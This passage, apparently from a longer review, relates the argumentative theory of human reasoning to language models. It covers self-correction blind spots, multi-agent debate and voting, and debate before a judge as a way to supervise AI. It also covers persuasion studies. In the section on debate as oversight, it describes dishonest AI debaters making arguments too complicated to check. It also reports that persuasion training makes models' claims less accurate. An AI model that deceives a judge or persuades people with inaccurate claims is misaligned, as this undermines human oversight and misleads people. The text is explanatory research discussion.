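Repeating a claim draws attention to it, whoever it is attributed to. Chen and colleagues tested for this by marking the copy with brackets or tags that named no speaker, and found that this effect accounted for part of the increase. The memory label also worked best in most of the mathematics tests, although a memory isn't obviously somebody else's opinion. So a model may mainly need the claim to be singled out. The labels did not make the final answers more accurate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

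Planted mistakes also make the asymmetry look larger than it is for models' real mistakes. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. In the selective laziness experiment, people rejected about two thirds of their own wrong arguments. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models often miss their own mistakes because they would miss the same mistakes in anyone's work.

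Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. In several collections of example answers used to train chat models, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from such a collection reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89 per cent.

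The large effect of a single word suggests that the blind spot is a habit learned from polished answers, not something that any reasoner must have. These tests also use wrong claims, so they can't show whether models judge other people's reasoning well or are just more inclined to contradict it than their own. In the human experiment, participants rejected many of their own right arguments as well as wrong ones.

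### A direct test with four models

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Pecher (2026) used this method to test the argumentative theory directly in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation from the University of Bath.

The main experiment used four models, ranging from Ministral 3, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to Mistral Large, with 675 billion. They answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, such as those about swallowing chewing gum. Each model then criticised every other model's answer and revised its own after reading the criticisms it received. The debate lasted four rounds, and Pecher ran it three times.

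The models' scores rose overall and moved closer together. Pecher then changed one feature of the debate at a time. When the critics supplied irrelevant remarks, the smaller models got worse and the larger ones hardly changed. When each model revised its answers alone, the scores stayed almost flat. Groups of four copies of the same model didn't improve either, whether the model was small, medium or large. On this evidence, models need both relevant criticism and partners that differ from them to improve, as the argumentative theory would lead us to expect.

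A simpler explanation is that weak models learned the answers from strong ones. Pecher compared by hand each model's answers to ten of the questions in the debate with its answers when it revised alone. Over the four rounds, the three smaller models gave 21 more correct answers in the debate than alone, out of 120, while Mistral Large gave seven fewer out of 40. Pecher gives the group's total gain as 18, but the figures for the individual models add up to 16, and two of those come from answers given before the debate began.

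Pecher also recorded whether each criticism supported the right answer. The results imply that a model's revised answer was right about 90 per cent of the time when the criticism supported the right answer, and about 53 per cent of the time when it didn't. The difference may reflect good judgement of arguments, but easy questions would also produce it, because the critics and the model would all get them right from the start. It would be more useful to know how often good criticism turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often bad criticism did the reverse.

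Earlier debates between models had often collapsed into polite agreement, so Pecher told the critics to point out errors rather than decide whether they agreed. This also partly explains their vigilance. Even so, wrong majorities sometimes talked a model out of a right answer. When a question depended on remembering an exact quotation, the models talked past one another. In a few debates, Qwen3 Coder gradually convinced the whole group that Mistral Large was also a Qwen3 Coder model, although the transcript plainly showed otherwise.

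Pecher did no significance tests and describes the findings as suggestive, but still concludes that any reasoner, not just one with our evolutionary history, may do better by arguing than by reasoning alone. If models benefit from discussion even though natural selection never shaped them, that is another reason not to treat the success of human groups as evidence of what human reasoning evolved to do.

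### Arguing or just voting

Pecher compared debate with solitary revision, but having several models vote on their first answers takes less computation. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. In the three forms of debate they tried, every copy could read all the others' responses, every copy could read only some of them, or a central copy could combine the responses into one. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets.

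| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

These debates ended with a vote, as do those described in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), so part of what debate seems to add may come from the vote. Longer debates did not help. When all the copies of Qwen could read one another's responses, their average score fell from 73.8 per cent after two rounds to 70.5 per cent after five.

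Qwen's results depend heavily on arithmetic, where voting scored 99 per cent and the form of debate that did best overall scored only 76 per cent. Without arithmetic, the two methods are nearly equal, at 73.2 per cent for voting and 73.4 per cent for debate. Llama still scored about two points higher with voting. The results therefore give little reason to use debate, though they don't show that it generally does harm.

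Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model that works much like drawing marbles from an urn. Each copy of the language model has an urn containing marbles of a different colour for each possible answer, and it answers by drawing one. After each round, it adds a marble for every answer it saw in that round, including its own. Suppose five copies each start with ten marbles, six of them for the right answer. On average, three copies will answer correctly, so each urn will gain three right marbles and two wrong ones. It will then hold nine right marbles out of 15, which is still 60 per cent.

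A debate may move the copies towards or away from the right answer, but on average they are no more likely to be right at the end than at the start. Such a process is called a *martingale*. Voting does better because chance errors tend to cancel out. If there are two possible answers and each of five copies independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time.

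In this mathematical model, each copy counts the others' answers but ignores their reasons, which are what matter in the argumentative theory. The copies are like the students who could see their neighbours' answers to a puzzle but couldn't discuss them, and the right answer hardly spread among those students. So the proof doesn't show that reasons are useless. The experiment is better evidence on whether exchanging reasons helps, because the real models could read one another's responses, and their average accuracy still barely changed from round to round.

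Argument can overturn a wrong majority, which voting cannot do. In five of the Neuchâtel groups, a single student convinced others who had all agreed on the same wrong answer. Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy of a model from changing its answer once it was right. With this help, five rounds of debate raised Qwen's average to 82.9 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent from voting. Right answers therefore do come up in these debates, but the models often abandon them. By contrast, people who had solved a puzzle almost never gave up their answer when they read an argument for a wrong one.

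A real system has no answer key, so Choi and colleagues tested two rules that rely on the majority's answer instead. Under one, each copy of the model kept its answer if it matched the majority's. Under the other, each copy switched to the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but on average both did slightly worse than simple voting.

If debate helps because models consider arguments on both sides, a single model might get the same benefit alone. In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, which was partly inspired by Mercier and Sperber, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) had a model write arguments for and against each possible answer and then choose the best-supported one. This beat both answering directly and writing an ordinary chain of thought in 38 of 81 combinations of model and task.

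That result is less impressive than it sounds because the method had two versions, and a win by either seems to count. If all four ways of asking were equally good, one of the two argument versions would come first about half the time. The method did best at judging the quality of arguments, which is close to what it asks a model to do. It made answers worse on some other tasks, and Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suggest that a capable model may abandon a right answer after building a good case for a wrong one.

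### What copies of one model lack

Human groups gain from discussion partly because their members make different mistakes. Copies of one model differ only through randomness in how they generate text. If training has given the model a misconception, all the copies will probably share it, and neither a vote nor a debate will remove it. In the extreme case, where five copies always give the same answer and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the group is also right 60 per cent of the time.

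Using different models helps, but perhaps less than hoped. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Another approach is to give the copies different roles. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer. The best debate among them scored 84.2 per cent, against 82.4 per cent for a vote. With a similar mix of roles on mathematics problems, voting scored 93.7 per cent and debate 89.0 per cent. A role may lead a copy to use knowledge it would otherwise have left unused, though it adds no new knowledge.

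People also bring different information to a discussion, whereas copies of one model have learned the same things and usually read the same question. An experimenter could give each copy different documents, as Stasser and Titus gave different facts to each member of their groups, and see whether the copies pool what they read. But the fairest comparison would be with one copy that reads everything. People need to talk partly because they can't read each other's minds, but a developer can often give one model all the documents.

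Finally, people have a stake in the outcome when they argue. A hunter who persuades the others to take the wrong path goes hungry with them. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) point out that people's critical thinking involves a stake in the knowledge they produce and in its consequences. A model that misleads its partners in one of these debates loses nothing. Developers can create something like a stake through training, but they have to choose whether to reward a model when the group is right or when its own side wins.

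### Debate before a judge

Some researchers design debates that reward models for winning. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The models don't have to agree or change their minds. This resembles the situation Mercier and Sperber describe, in which speakers are one-sided and the listener tries to be fair.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between models in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they can't check directly. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that an honest debater would have the advantage. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time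 when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate between language models helps judges answer questions correctly. The debaters had read a story, and the judges, who hadn't, had to answer a question about it. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. When the judges were language models, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, presumably because a skilled debater can find more support for a true answer than for a false one.

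The debaters in that study had information that the judge lacked, and could back up their claims by quoting the story. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when only the debaters could see a text. When the judge had all the information but was a weaker reasoner, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore be better at passing on facts than at making up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

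A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that addresses this problem. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof concerns ideal debaters, so researchers will have to test whether real models come close enough for it to apply.

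### People as judges of machine arguments

Debate before a judge works only if the judge is more easily persuaded of what is true than of what is false. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

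Success at raising money does not measure accuracy, because a donation is neither right nor wrong. An earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg provides more direct evidence about accuracy. In 2025, he and his colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the models' factual claims. Training a model for persuasion could increase its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51 per cent. The most persuasive models tended to include many factual claims in their messages, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

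These people responded to reasons, as the argumentative theory predicts, but had little chance to check them. Coherence checking doesn't help much with a statistic on a subject the listener knows little about. A human speaker can recall only so many facts in a conversation and may lose the listener's trust if she makes some up, while a model can produce new claims faster than anyone can look them up.

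Persuasion and accuracy can also go together. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and a professional fact-checker judged nearly all of a sample of the model's claims to be true. Because the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the conspiracy theory, the experiment shows that people will accept good arguments from a machine, but it did not test whether they would resist bad ones.

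Hearing a second model argue the other side should make bad arguments easier to resist. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after consulting either a single AI adviser, which might be defending a false answer, or two advisers arguing against each other. People judged the claims about 10 per cent more accurately after the debate. Those who held mainstream views gained the most, but the debate also helped sceptics who started out wrong.

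Musi and her colleagues would rather have models question people than persuade them. They propose "reasonable parrots", models that ask users for their reasons, raise objections and suggest alternatives. In their example, a child asks for help persuading her parents to buy her a new smartphone, and the parrots ask why she needs one and how her parents might object. The proposal includes sample conversations but no experiment. An experiment could test whether people who had practised with the parrots found more faults in their own next argument when working alone.
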